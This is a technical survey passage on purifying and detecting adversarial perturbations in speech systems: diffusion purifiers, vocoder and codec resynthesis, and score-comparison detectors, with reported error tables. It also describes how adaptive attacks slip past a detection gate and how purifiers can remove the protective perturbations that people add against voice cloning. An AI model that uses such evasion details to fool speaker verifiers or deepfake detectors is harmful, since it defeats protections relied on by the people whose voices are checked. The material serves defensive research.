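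$$p\,e^{-x/2}=C\,\frac{e^{x}}{\sqrt{e^{x}-1}}+C_s$$

They illustrate this with p = 1, C = 0.1 and no C_s, and find one solution, but there are two, near x = 0.01 and x = 2.25. The first is a local maximum. With C above about 0.4 there is no solution, and the sum is smallest with no purification. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee a useful step, so a builder has to find one by experiment, as Guo and colleagues did.

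#### How far the results go

Guo and colleagues count a purification as successful if the character error rate is below 25 per cent. By that standard, WavePurifier succeeded on 98 per cent of recordings for Carlini and Wagner's attack and on all recordings for the other two attacks, while the fixed filters and noise-reduction methods succeeded on at most 64 per cent. The standard is lenient, though, since the word error rate after purification was about 30 per cent under SpecPatch.

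A voice assistant may still be able to act on such a transcript, depending on how it processes the text after recognition. In a small trial with ten attacked recordings of two commands, spelling correctors hardly helped. Matching the transcript against a list of known commands lowered WavePurifier's character error to about 5 per cent, but raised the error of the other defences, whose transcripts were often too damaged to match anything. Matching works for a smart speaker with a fixed set of commands, but would not help with dictation, where nobody can list the possible sentences in advance.

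The reported figures are probably optimistic because Guo and colleagues appear to have chosen the steps on the same recordings they used for the results. They give no error rates for clean commands after purification, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown. They also tested ten attacked recordings with added background noise, and at most one failed, even with noise ten times as strong as the speech. That result is surprisingly good, but the sample is small.

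None of the attacks was adaptive. Computing gradients through the three diffusion runs needed more than the 11 GB of memory on the researchers' graphics card, and they argue that this makes such an attack impractical. But an attacker can rent a larger card and needs to compute a recording only once. The researchers also cite earlier diffusion purifiers, which had shown robustness of about 70 per cent against adaptive attacks, but later tests on images reduced that figure considerably.

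### Keeping the voice

Light purification may distort a speaker's identity before it makes the words harder to recognise. In a 2026 comparison, Bai and colleagues ran AudioPure with a single step on clean recordings. The equal error rate of a speaker verifier rose from 1.25 to 2.90 per cent, while the word error rate of the Whisper speech recogniser fell from 3.88 to 3.20 per cent. The two error rates were measured on different collections of speech, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an accurate transcript is weak evidence that the speaker's identity has survived.

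*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) introduces DAP, a purifier designed for this task. DAP gives the DiffWave network a spectrogram of the recording as an additional input. The spectrogram shows where the words are and how the voice's energy is distributed, so the network has less to infer than AudioPure's.

But the spectrogram comes from the suspect recording, so it also contains the perturbation. That may be why DAP, unlike AudioPure, trains on attacked recordings, which are generated by PGD attacks on the verifier.

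Two papers with the same first author describe DAP's use of noise differently. In the 2023 paper, DAP adds noise to the attacked recording and then removes it in six large steps. According to the 2026 paper, DAP adds no noise and runs the whole reverse process directly on the attacked recording, with a mel spectrogram as an additional input. This keeps the sound quality higher but takes longer and requires a large amount of attacked audio for training.

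The published numbers fit the later account better. Adding the full noise of the six-step schedule to speech with an average level of 0.1 would leave the speech about 20 dB quieter than the noise. The network would then have to generate an almost entirely new waveform from the spectrogram, and such waveforms rarely match the original sample by sample. DAP's output matches it fairly well, with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 11.5 dB. Anyone rebuilding DAP should try both versions.

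#### DAP's results

Bai, Zhang and Li tested DAP on 1,000 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, using the ECAPA-TDNN verifier. They used two attacks, PGD under an L2 limit and the basic iterative method (BIM), a similar attack under an L∞ limit. Both ran for 50 steps and added perturbations about 40 dB quieter than the speech. The table gives equal error rates in per cent.

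| Purifier | No attack | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Median filter | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| DAP, 1,000 training steps | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DAP, 80,000 training steps | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

DAP preserved clean recordings better after 80,000 training steps than after 1,000, but its error under PGD doubled. This may be because the better-trained network reproduces its input more faithfully, including the perturbation. If so, the number of training steps would be another way to control purification strength, alongside the amount of noise.

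Adding noise alone protected the verifier about as well as the briefly trained DAP. Their results differ by a few tenths of a point, which is only a handful of decisions in 1,000 trials. But DAP's output sounded better. It scored 3.1 on PESQ, a standard measure that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality and runs to about 4.5, while speech with added noise scored 1.6. Five listeners also compared 50 purified samples with the originals. They heard no difference in 52 per cent of cases, slight noise in 36 per cent and significant noise in 12 per cent. The better sound may not justify using a diffusion model if only a machine processes the speech. It matters more when a person also hears the call or when the recording has to serve as evidence.

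DAP also protected a second verifier, Fast-ResNet34, keeping its error at or below about 3 per cent for attacks of up to 100 steps. In all these tests the attacker was unaware of the purifier. DAP may also fail against an attacker who knows about it, because it was trained on precomputed attacks. Conv-TasNet, a speech-separation network that Wu and colleagues trained in a similar way, failed once the attacker could compute gradients through it. DAP has also done worse in later tests without an adaptive attacker. For example, Bai and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 28 per cent under a different 50-step attack.

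### Adding a transcript

In *Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier diffusion purifiers produced sound of too low quality and ignored the text of what the speaker said. Their proposed successor, TDAP, gives the purifier text as well as audio.

The network can use a transcript to predict which sounds are likely. If the word is "six", a burst of high-frequency hiss at the start is probably an "s" and should stay, while the same hiss in the middle of a vowel is more likely to be noise. The transcript should therefore help most with quiet consonants and other sounds that resemble noise, but it contains no information about the speaker's voice.

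*MDD* (2025) gives an idea of that limit. It describes a related method, a text-conditioned diffusion model trained to restore a mel spectrogram after parts of it have been masked and noised. Bai and colleagues report that it detects 94 per cent of attacked recordings at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but that the equal error rate on its restored speech is 18 per cent, compared with about 3.6 per cent for AudioPure under the same attack. Text and the surrounding sound may be enough to restore a plausible word in a masked region, but apparently not the speaker's own way of saying it.

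Unless the system asks for a fixed passphrase, a speech recogniser has to produce the transcript from the same suspect recording. Attacks on speaker verification may do little damage to that transcript. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Whisper's transcripts of recordings attacked to mislead a verifier differed from its transcripts of the clean versions by under 5 per cent of words. But an attacker who knows that the purifier uses a transcript could try to mislead the recogniser too.

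A wrong transcript would direct the purifier towards the wrong sounds. Presumably, the audio would mostly override the mistake if the text has little influence on the model, but if the text has a strong influence, the purifier could alter the speech to match the mistake and might also change the voice.

Using a transcript to guide the purifier is circular in speech recognition, because the transcript has to come from a recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the recogniser output exactly the attacker's phrase, so a purifier guided by that output could help insert the phrase into the audio. A second recogniser of a different design would be safer, but if its transcript is reliable enough to guide the purifier, the system could use that transcript as its output.

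### When the purifier removes the evidence

To fool a deepfake detector, an attacker takes a synthetic recording that the detector would catch and adds a perturbation that makes it pass as human. If a purifier removes the traces of synthesis along with the perturbation, it also helps the attacker.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* deals with this in two ways. The diffusion model trains on synthetic as well as human speech, so traces of synthesis are part of what it learns to reproduce. And the system, called DGAP, purifies strongly only when it suspects an attack:

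1. **Probe.** Purify the recording v lightly, and compute the score gap d = s(v) − s(v̂), where v̂ is the lightly purified copy and s is the detector's score for "human".
2. **Gate.** Compare d with a threshold η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on unattacked recordings and γ sets how cautious the gate is.
3. **Purify.** If d is above η, purify the original recording strongly and give the result to the detector. Otherwise, give the detector the original.

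This approach relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile. Light purification barely changes the score of an ordinary recording, human or synthetic, but it often moves an attacked recording's score back towards "synthetic".

One experiment compared results with and without the gate for AASIST, one of the three detectors tested. Without the gate, the system purified every recording. At 160 steps, the equal error rate was 1.9 per cent on unattacked recordings and 20.8 per cent under an L∞ attack. At 280 steps, these rose to 6.3 and 24.4 per cent. With the gate, the rates at 280 steps were 2.3 and 9.3 per cent. Much of the gain under attack probably comes from the human recordings in the test, which mostly pass through unchanged and so remain easy to tell from the purified fakes.

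Purifying frequency bands separately, as WavePurifier does, gave no consistent benefit here. With the same diffusion model, it did slightly worse overall than uniform purification on two of the detectors and slightly better on the third. This may be because Guo and colleagues chose their bands and steps to recover words.

An attacker can also target the gate. In an adaptive test on 120 human and 120 synthetic recordings, the attacker included the probe and the gate in the optimisation and kept most score gaps just below the threshold. The gate then flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, compared with over 90 per cent before. With DGAP, AASIST's equal error rate under attack was 25 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for simple quantisation, which rounds the samples to coarser values. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, DGAP was still the best defence tested, at 13.3 per cent. When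 computing gradients, the attack treated the purifier as if it left the audio unchanged. This takes less computation than differentiating through the purifier but is less accurate, so a stronger attack could well do more damage.

### Removing protective perturbations

Speakers can also add perturbations to their own recordings to prevent voice cloning. A zero-shot text-to-speech system imitates a voice from a short reference recording, which it may summarise as a speaker embedding. If a perturbation shifts that embedding far enough, the system produces someone else's voice. Attacks on speaker verifiers use the same kind of perturbation, and a purifier can't distinguish an attacker's perturbation from one added by the owner of the voice.

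*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero Shot Text* (2025) examines such perturbations as attacks on text-to-speech systems. It reports that diffusion purification of the audio and adversarial training of the model can both reduce their effect significantly. This also means that a purifier can weaken a perturbation that someone relies on for protection.

DAP's results suggest, indirectly, that purification preserves most of what identifies the speaker. It reduced the verifier's equal error rate on attacked recordings from about 92 per cent to between 2 and 7 per cent. However, those perturbations were not designed to resist purification, and a recording that passes verification may still produce a clone that sounds poor to listeners.

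Someone cloning a voice can also afford to wait, since delay hardly matters to them. A published recording keeps the perturbation it was released with, while the cloner can try several purifiers at different strengths, including ones developed after the release, and keep the best result. Protective perturbations may make a voice harder to clone, but it would be unwise to publish a recording assuming that they prevent cloning.

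### What each task has to keep

One purifier may not suit every system that receives the same recording. For example, a bank that checks both who is calling and whether the voice is synthetic should not automatically give its deepfake detector the audio it purified for the speaker verifier.

| Task | Words | Speaker | Signs of synthesis | What to check on unattacked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
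| Speech recognition | All of them | Not needed | Not needed | Word error rate, and which words changed |
| Speaker verification | Only if there is a passphrase | Essential | Not needed by the verifier itself | How often the true speaker fails at the threshold in use |
| Deepfake detection | Not needed | Usually not needed | Essential | How often synthetic speech passes as human |
| Voice cloning from a reference recording | Usually not needed | Essential | Not needed | How closely the clone resembles the speaker |
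| Audio-language model | All of them | When the answer depends on who is speaking or how | Only if the user asks about them | Correct answers, including questions about voice and tone |

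## Rebuilding speech with a vocoder or a neural codec

A purifier can also reduce the recording to a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or a stream of discrete codes, and generate a new waveform from that description alone. This removes any detail the description doesn't capture, which may include the perturbation, but a perturbation that is captured may reappear in the new waveform. Resynthesis takes one pass through a network instead of the repeated denoising steps of a diffusion model.

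### From waveform to mel spectrogram to vocoder

The vocoder route works as follows:

1. Compute the recording's mel spectrogram, with the strength in each band on a logarithmic scale. This merges neighbouring frequencies and discards the phase.
2. Generate a waveform from the spectrogram with a vocoder.
3. Give the waveform to the unchanged protected system.

Step 2 can be done without a neural network. The mel inversion in *WaveGuard* undoes the logarithm, spreads each band's strength back over its frequencies with an approximate inverse of the mel conversion, and estimates the missing phase with a fixed algorithm such as Griffin-Lim. A neural vocoder instead learns from recordings of real speech which waveform goes with a given spectrogram. Parallel WaveGAN, which several of the experiments below use, generates all the samples at once.

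The settings determine how much detail this process loses. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses 50-millisecond windows that start every 12.5 milliseconds, and 80 mel bands. At 16 kHz, each window holds 800 samples and gives 401 distinct frequencies, which the mel step merges into the 80 bands. This reduces a second of speech from 16,000 numbers to 6,400 and loses the exact position of a narrow peak within a band.

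Discarding the phase makes reconstruction harder but doesn't by itself erase a perturbation. With these settings, each moment of sound falls in four windows, and the waveform has to match the frequency strengths in all four. Before the mel step merges the frequencies, those strengths are usually enough to determine the waveform almost completely.

### From waveform to codes to decoder

Engineers designed neural codecs to compress audio for transmission and storage. A typical one turns a recording into codes and back like this:

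1. An encoder network converts the waveform into feature vectors, for example 50 a second.
2. For each vector, the codec finds the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that it learned in training, and records the entry's number.
3. It subtracts that entry from the vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and continues in the same way through the other codebooks.
4. It adds up the chosen entries, and a decoder network generates a new waveform from the sums.

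Steps 2 and 3 are called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.

The compression is large. One second of speech at 16 kHz and 16 bits a sample takes up 256 kbit. A codec with 50 frames a second, eight codebooks and 1,024 entries in each keeps 4 kbit, because choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits:

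$$16{,}000\times16=256{,}000\ \text{bits}\qquad 50\times8\times\log_2 1{,}024=4{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

The codec encodes every 320 samples in 80 bits instead of 5,120, and the decoder has to fill in the lost detail from what it learned about speech.

In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) argue that passing speech through a neural codec should remove adversarial perturbations. A codec keeps essential information and drops what is redundant, and an inaudible perturbation ought to be redundant.

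The codec's low bit rate doesn't guarantee that it removes an attack, though it may often do so. One of the target phrases in *WaveGuard* is "browse to evil dot com", which has 22 characters. Spelling it out with 26 letters and a space takes about 105 bits, and the codec keeps 4,000 bits per second. An attacker who wants a speaker verifier to accept an impostor needs to change only one yes-or-no decision. The codes have ample room for an attack, so the protection depends on which differences between recordings they preserve.

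Quantisation removes a small perturbation from a code if the vector stays closest to the same codebook entry, but the code changes if the perturbation moves the vector closer to another entry. If the boundaries between entries are one unit apart, a shift of 0.1 changes the code about one time in ten. The later codebooks divide up smaller remainders, so the same shift should change their codes more often. In principle, dropping the last few codebooks therefore makes a codec a stronger purifier, though the voice loses detail. When a code does change, the decoded sound may move farther than the perturbation moved the input, and an attacker could search for such cases.

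### How a perturbation gets through a vocoder

Write M for the computation of the mel spectrogram and V for the vocoder. A good vocoder produces a waveform whose mel spectrogram matches the one it started from, so for an attacked recording

$$M\big(V(M(x+\delta))\big)\approx M(x+\delta)$$

The right-hand side is the input the protected model would have received without the purifier. A recogniser, verifier or audio-language model that computes the same mel features therefore gets nearly the same input, so the attack should still work.

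If a model reads only mel features, any attack that fools it must change those features. The fact that some other perturbations leave no trace in a mel spectrogram therefore does not help defend it. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that change the acoustic features directly, without computing a waveform.

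Training tends to make vocoders reproduce spectrograms closely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) tests a WaveGAN vocoder as a defence, and part of its training penalises differences between the spectrograms of the original and rebuilt speech. This improves the sound, but a vocoder that reproduces every detail of a spectrogram also reproduces the attacker's changes to it.

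The vocoder could still weaken the attack in two ways. Its errors may disrupt a fragile perturbation. It has also learned only from natural speech, so it might replace an unnatural spectrogram with the nearest natural one. Wu, Hsu and colleagues expected this second effect to pull attacked recordings back towards genuine speech.

They tested this on speaker verification, using the 37,720 pairs of recordings in the VoxCeleb1 test set and attacking with the basic iterative method. The attacker computed gradients through the verifier but not through the vocoder. Chen, Du and colleagues later tested codecs the same way, and their error rates without a defence agree with the earlier ones. The table gives equal error rates in per cent after resynthesis. The perturbation limits appear to be on the 16-bit scale, where 10 corresponds to about 0.0003, less than a sixth of the limit in the main AudioPure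 tests.

| Resynthesis | No attack | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 74.0 | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 3.9 | 39.5 | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 3.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 65.4 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 3.4 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 65.8 |
| FunCodec, 16 kbit/s | 3.5 | 27.9 | 51.0 | 66.2 |
| Descript Audio Codec, 6 kbit/s | 3.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 40.8 |

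Parallel WaveGAN removed no more of the attack than Griffin-Lim when both rebuilt speech from mel spectrograms, although Griffin-Lim is not trained on speech. If the vocoder's training corrected attacked spectrograms, Parallel WaveGAN should have done clearly better. Merging frequencies into mel bands seems to matter more. At limit 10, Griffin-Lim left an error of 49.8 per cent from the mel spectrogram and 66.7 per cent from the full spectrogram, which lacks only the phase.

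Every method except the Descript codec left the verifier at about the level of random guessing, or worse, when the perturbations were still very small. Wu, Hsu and colleagues conclude that vocoders alone do not work as purifiers for speaker verification.

*WaveGuard* reports more favourable results for speech recognition, but its mel inversion is cruder. It found that the rebuilt recording's mel features differ from the original's because of errors in estimating the strength and phase of each frequency. Those errors help the defence by breaking the approximation that the argument above depends on. A modern neural vocoder would make smaller errors and might let more of the attack through.

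### When different mel settings help

The argument depends on the vocoder and the protected model computing the same features. If the vocoder's features are coarser, some perturbations should disappear. This prediction is based on how the features work, since none of the experiments here varied the mel settings alone.

Suppose two neighbouring bands of the protected model fall inside one wider band of the vocoder. An attacker raises the energy in one from 1.0 to 1.2 and lowers it in the other from 1.0 to 0.8. The wide band contains 2.0 either way, so the change doesn't reach the vocoder, which divides the energy between the two narrower bands as it would in ordinary speech. Longer windows similarly average over quick changes that a model with shorter windows would detect. A vocoder that doesn't use frequencies above 7.6 kHz also removes anything the attacker added there.

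Finer settings than the model's give no such protection. The vocoder then records everything the model can use, and probably more.

Wu, Hsu and colleagues partly test this, because their vocoder and verifier used different settings. The vocoder's windows were twice as long as the verifier's, which should have helped, but it also had 80 bands to the verifier's 64, which should not have. The perturbations largely survived, so a mismatch of this size is evidently not enough to remove them. A vocoder with 40 bands might remove more, but it would also lose more of the voice.

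The case for resynthesis is stronger when the target model reads the waveform directly, as the M5 digit classifier in the AudioPure tests does. An attack on such a model may depend on phase or very fine frequency detail, which the mel spectrogram discards. But an attacker who knows the vocoder's settings can search only for perturbations that the mel spectrogram preserves.

### Comparing scores before and after resynthesis

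Although Parallel WaveGAN purified poorly, it worked well as a detector. Wu, Hsu and colleagues use much the same test as the probe in DGAP, the deepfake defence, and compare the verifier's score for the original recording (s) with its score for the rebuilt one (s′):

$$d=|s-s'|$$

As in DGAP, the operator sets the threshold using only unattacked recordings, allowing a chosen share of them, for example 1 per cent, to exceed it. This requires no knowledge of the attack.

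Comparing a recording's scores before and after resynthesis can reveal an attack even when purification fails. Suppose the verifier accepts scores above 0.5, and an attack raises an impostor's score from 0.2 to 0.9. If resynthesis lowers it to 0.6, the verifier still accepts the impostor, but the score has changed by 0.3, whereas a genuine recording's score might change by only 0.02. In tests by Chen, Du and colleagues, the differences for attacked recordings were most often around 0.3 with the Descript codec and 0.4 with FunCodec, while those for genuine recordings were close to zero.

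The next table gives the percentage of attacked recordings that each detector caught in the same speaker-verification test, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of genuine recordings.

| Resynthesis | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 56.4 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 56.1 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 81.6 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
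| Parallel WaveGAN, trained on other speech | 70.2 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| FunCodec, 16 kbit/s | 86.3 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| Descript Audio Codec, 6 kbit/s | 91.0 | 97.9 | 99.3 |

Parallel WaveGAN is far better than Griffin-Lim for detecting attacks, even though the two purify about equally well. Griffin-Lim's distortions shift the scores of genuine speech more than Parallel WaveGAN does, so the detection threshold has to be higher and more attacks stay below it.

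For the fourth row, Wu, Hsu and colleagues trained the vocoder on a collection covering six languages and more than 600 speakers instead of on VoxCeleb1. They describe their method as independent of the dataset, and it still works with this vocoder, but at limit 5 it misses 30 per cent of attacks instead of 18.

#### Choosing a codec for detection

Chen, Du and colleagues compared 15 versions of six open-source codecs. At limit 10 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, detection rates ranged from 32 to 98 per cent, and the bit rate explained only part of this:

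| Codec | Bit rate (kbit/s) | Codebooks | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 24 kHz | 1.5 | 2 | 31.8 |
| AcademiCodec, 16 kHz | 2 | 4 | 71.4 |
| SpeechTokenizer, 16 kHz | 4 | 8 | 86.7 |
| Descript Audio Codec, 16 kHz | 6 | 12 | 97.9 |
| AudioDec, 24 kHz | 6.4 | 8 | 71.1 |
| Descript Audio Codec, 24 kHz | 24 | 32 | 97.2 |

SpeechTokenizer uses eight codebooks and 4 kbit a second, as in the worked example above. EnCodec's failure fits the explanation for Griffin-Lim. The score differences of genuine and attacked recordings overlapped, presumably because EnCodec lost so much of each voice with only two codebooks. The two-codebook setting is more at fault than the codec, since Chen, Du and colleagues list an earlier EnCodec detector that caught 95.9 per cent of attacked recordings at the larger limit of 15. AudioDec did much worse than the Descript codec at nearly the same bit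 rate, so what a codec learned to preserve also matters, and candidates need testing on the verifier they will protect.

#### What a detector can miss

Score comparison fails when the attack survives the transformation intact, because s and s′ are then both high and nearly equal. In Wu, Hsu and colleagues' tests, detection with a simple Gaussian filter caught 69 per cent of attacks at a perturbation limit of 5 but only 35 per cent at a limit of 20, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The larger perturbations probably kept most of their effect after filtering. Detection with Parallel WaveGAN did not decline this way within the tested range, but the attacker was not trying to make the perturbation survive the vocoder.

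At this setting, the detector wrongly flags one honest caller in a hundred, in addition to those the verifier rejects. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, Parallel WaveGAN caught 88.6 per cent of attacks at limit 10, and the Descript codec caught about 95 per cent.

### Comparing transcripts

The same idea works for speech recognition by comparing transcripts instead of scores. *WaveGuard* transcribes the recording before and after a transformation and flags it as adversarial if the character error rate between the two transcripts is high. The tests used 100 clips from the Common Voice collection and attacks that did not account for the defence.

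In *WaveGuard*, mel inversion with 80 bands detected three targeted attacks with 100 per cent accuracy, and a universal perturbation, a single sound that disrupts the transcript of any speech, with 92 per cent accuracy. Lowering the sampling rate and raising it again also gave 100 per cent on the targeted attacks, and 88 per cent on the universal one. These attacks were so fragile that almost any disturbance exposed them. *WaveGuard* used separate adaptive tests to support its stronger claim that mel inversion resists an attacker who differentiates through it, unless the perturbation becomes clearly audible.

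Linear predictive coding, a much older way of compressing speech, was another of the transformations. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the previous ones plus an excitation signal e, which stands for the sound of the vocal cords or of turbulent breath:

$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

*WaveGuard* uses p = 20, recomputes the weights every 12.5 milliseconds and replaces the excitation with random noise. The words remain because the weights describe the shape of the vocal tract. The pitch is lost with the excitation, so the result should sound like a whisper. This method detected all the targeted attacks and 83 per cent of those using the universal perturbation. It would be a poor choice in front of a speaker verifier because it discards much of what identifies the voice.

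Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the original words. In one example from *WaveGuard*, Carlini and Wagner's attack had changed "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" into the phrase about "evil dot com". Mel inversion restored the whole sentence except for one letter. Recovery was easiest for Qin-I, the attack that uses a model of hearing to hide the perturbation. It was much harder for a version designed to be robust to room acoustics. Some transformations turned that attack's output into nonsense that matched neither the speaker's words nor the attacker's, so the system could detect the attack but not recover the speaker's command.

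### What resynthesis achieves as a purifier

Joshi and colleagues reached 93 per cent accuracy with Parallel WaveGAN and added noise, the best result for a vocoder as a purifier. The combination raised accuracy by more than 90 percentage points over the unprotected system against the basic iterative method with an L∞ limit above 0.001, and against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The result is more convincing because the attacker had access to the defence.

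Joshi and colleagues' result appears to contradict that of Wu, Hsu and colleagues, who found that a vocoder of the same type protected a verifier poorly from much smaller perturbations. But the tasks differ. Joshi and colleagues' system chose the speaker from a fixed list, and their attacks aimed at any wrong answer, whereas the verifier had to accept or reject speakers who were absent from its training data. The added noise may be the more important difference. The comparison with DAP showed that noise alone protects speaker verifiers well against attackers who do not adapt to it, so the 93 per cent cannot be credited to the vocoder alone.

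The Descript codec did better than the vocoder in the verification test, but its equal error rate of 29 per cent under a small perturbation is still too high to rely on. Chen, Du and colleagues plotted errors on genuine speech against errors under attack and found that no codec kept both low.

A codec's training data matter even more for purification than for detection. For comparison, *MDD* retrained three codecs under the same conditions as its own diffusion model, which was trained on about 100 hours of audiobooks. The table gives equal error rates (%) for speaker verification.

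| Purifier | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 73.2 |
| AcademiCodec, retrained | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| SpeechTokenizer, retrained | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| Descript Audio Codec, retrained | 33.0 | 35.0 |

In Chen, Du and colleagues' test, the Descript codec with its released weights raised the error rate on genuine speech by less than half a point. After retraining on a small collection, it raised that rate by more than 30 points. Each retrained codec removed nearly all the effect of the attack, so attacked and genuine recordings gave almost the same error rate, but it also removed the information that identifies the speaker. A small gap between the two error rates therefore indicates a good purifier only if the error rate on genuine speech is also low.

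### Diffusion on the mel spectrogram, then a vocoder

A vocoder mostly reproduces the spectrogram it receives, so one remedy is to clean the spectrogram first. Two-stage diffusion purification (TDP), which Bai, Zhang and Li published in 2024 for speaker verification, runs diffusion in a latent space of the mel spectrogram and then uses a vocoder to produce the waveform. The vocoder's faithfulness is an advantage here because the diffusion model has already done the purifying.

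Bai and colleagues say TDP is more efficient than earlier diffusion purifiers, but do not include it in their measurements. The gain probably comes from giving the network fewer positions to process. At every denoising step, a waveform model computes features at 16,000 points for each second of speech. A mel spectrogram with a column every 10 milliseconds has only 100 points in time per second, although each holds about 80 numbers. The vocoder adds computation, but it runs only once, regardless of the number of denoising steps.

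Sound quality suffers, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the vocoder. The vocoder has to generate the phase and the detail within each band. It has also usually been trained on spectrograms of real recordings, and a denoised spectrogram may be smoother than any of these, so further errors are likely.

Signal-to-distortion ratio makes any resynthesised speech look worse than it sounds. It compares waveforms sample by sample, so a change of phase that nobody would hear still lowers the score. In Bai and colleagues' tests on clean speech, the SpeechTokenizer codec had a ratio of only 1.4 dB, compared with 14.9 dB for AudioPure, yet a model that predicts listeners' ratings gave the codec 3.9 and AudioPure 2.0. A builder should use listening tests or predicted ratings alongside the ratio.

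*MDD*, the transcript-guided method from the previous section, has a similar structure. It hides 16-by-16 patches of the mel spectrogram x₀, giving a masked copy x_m, and moves x₀ towards that copy plus a little noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(x_m+0.1\,\epsilon\big)$$

The forward process of this diffusion model ends at a slightly noisy spectrogram with gaps in it, rather than at pure noise as in an ordinary diffusion model, so the network can use most of the original as a guide while it fills the gaps. A released HiFi-GAN vocoder, which was not used in training the diffusion model, then generates the waveform.

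The share of the spectrogram hidden acts as the purification strength:

| Share masked | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| 25% | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| 100% | 49.4 | 50.0 |

These are equal error rates in per cent, from the same test used for the retrained codecs. Hiding 10 per cent gave the best balance, though it still nearly tripled the error on genuine speech from its original 1.4 per cent. With everything hidden, only the transcript guides the network, and the verifier performs no better than chance.

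The diffusion stage probably causes more of this damage than the vocoder. In Wu, Hsu and colleagues' test, Parallel WaveGAN on its own raised the error on genuine speech by only about half a point, although that test used a different vocoder and verifier. The 18 per cent error that remains under attack suggests that part of the perturbation passes through the visible 90 per cent of the spectrogram and the vocoder then restores it.

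The vocoder is unnecessary when an operator can give features directly to the protected model. AudioPure's spectrogram version worked this way, which avoided the extra delay and distortion. A purifier needs the vocoder when the protected system accepts only audio, or when several systems that take different features as input share the same purified recording.

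## How much noise to add, and whether denoising is needed

The best purification step n* depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can use. In speaker verification, there is evidence that the added noise provides nearly all the protection. If so, a purifier could skip denoising, which is the slowest part.

### Choosing n* from a table

Wu and colleagues measured AudioPure's accuracy on spoken digits for four perturbation limits and several values of n*. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD and computed gradients through the purifier. The table gives the percentage of attacked digits that the system classified correctly, with the best result for each limit in bold. The first row follows from the 200-step noise schedule.

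| | n* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| Limit 0.002 | 3 | **94** | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| Limit 0.004 | 0 | 76 | **89** | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| Limit 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | **85** | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Limit 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | **69** | 57 | 63 |

Larger perturbations need more noise, but the best noise level grows only about fourfold from the first attack to the last, while the perturbation limit grows eightfold. In every case the best noise has a standard deviation between 2.4 and 5 times the perturbation limit, which is a reasonable range to start a search.

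To choose n*, a builder decides the largest perturbation the system should withstand, then picks the column with the highest worst-case accuracy up to that limit. For attacks up to 0.008, that is n* = 3, where accuracy never falls below 85 per cent. For attacks up to 0.016, it is n* = 5, with a worst result of 69 per cent.

Using too few steps hurts accuracy more than using too many. One step works best against the smallest attack, but leaves only 27 per cent accuracy at an attack limit of 0.008. Five steps lose ten points against the smallest attack, but do nearly as well as three at 0.008. Adding steps also reduces accuracy on clean recordings only slightly, from 100 per cent at one step to 97 at three and 96 at five.

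No setting protects against every attack. At n* = 5, accuracy was 67 per cent for a perturbation limit of 0.02, 42 per cent for 0.03, 14 per cent for 0.04 and zero for 0.05. It collapses when the limit roughly reaches the standard deviation of the noise, 0.039. Attacks that strong are noticeable, since a limit of 0.03 already distorts the audio significantly, according to Wu and colleagues.

A ten-step attack is too weak to settle the choice of n*. Against the smallest perturbations, AudioPure's accuracy at n* = 3 fell by another five points when the attack ran longer, and it levelled off only after about 70 steps. A builder should redo the table with attacks at least that long, using their own recordings and noise schedule. Differences of a few points between columns also mean little. In the last row, accuracy drops to 57 per cent at n* = 7 and recovers to 63 at n* = 10, which is probably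 chance.

### Too little noise and lost speech

With too little noise, the adversarial perturbation remains effective. Accuracy on clean recordings stays high, but at n* = 1, accuracy under attack falls from 94 per cent to zero as the limit on perturbation size rises.

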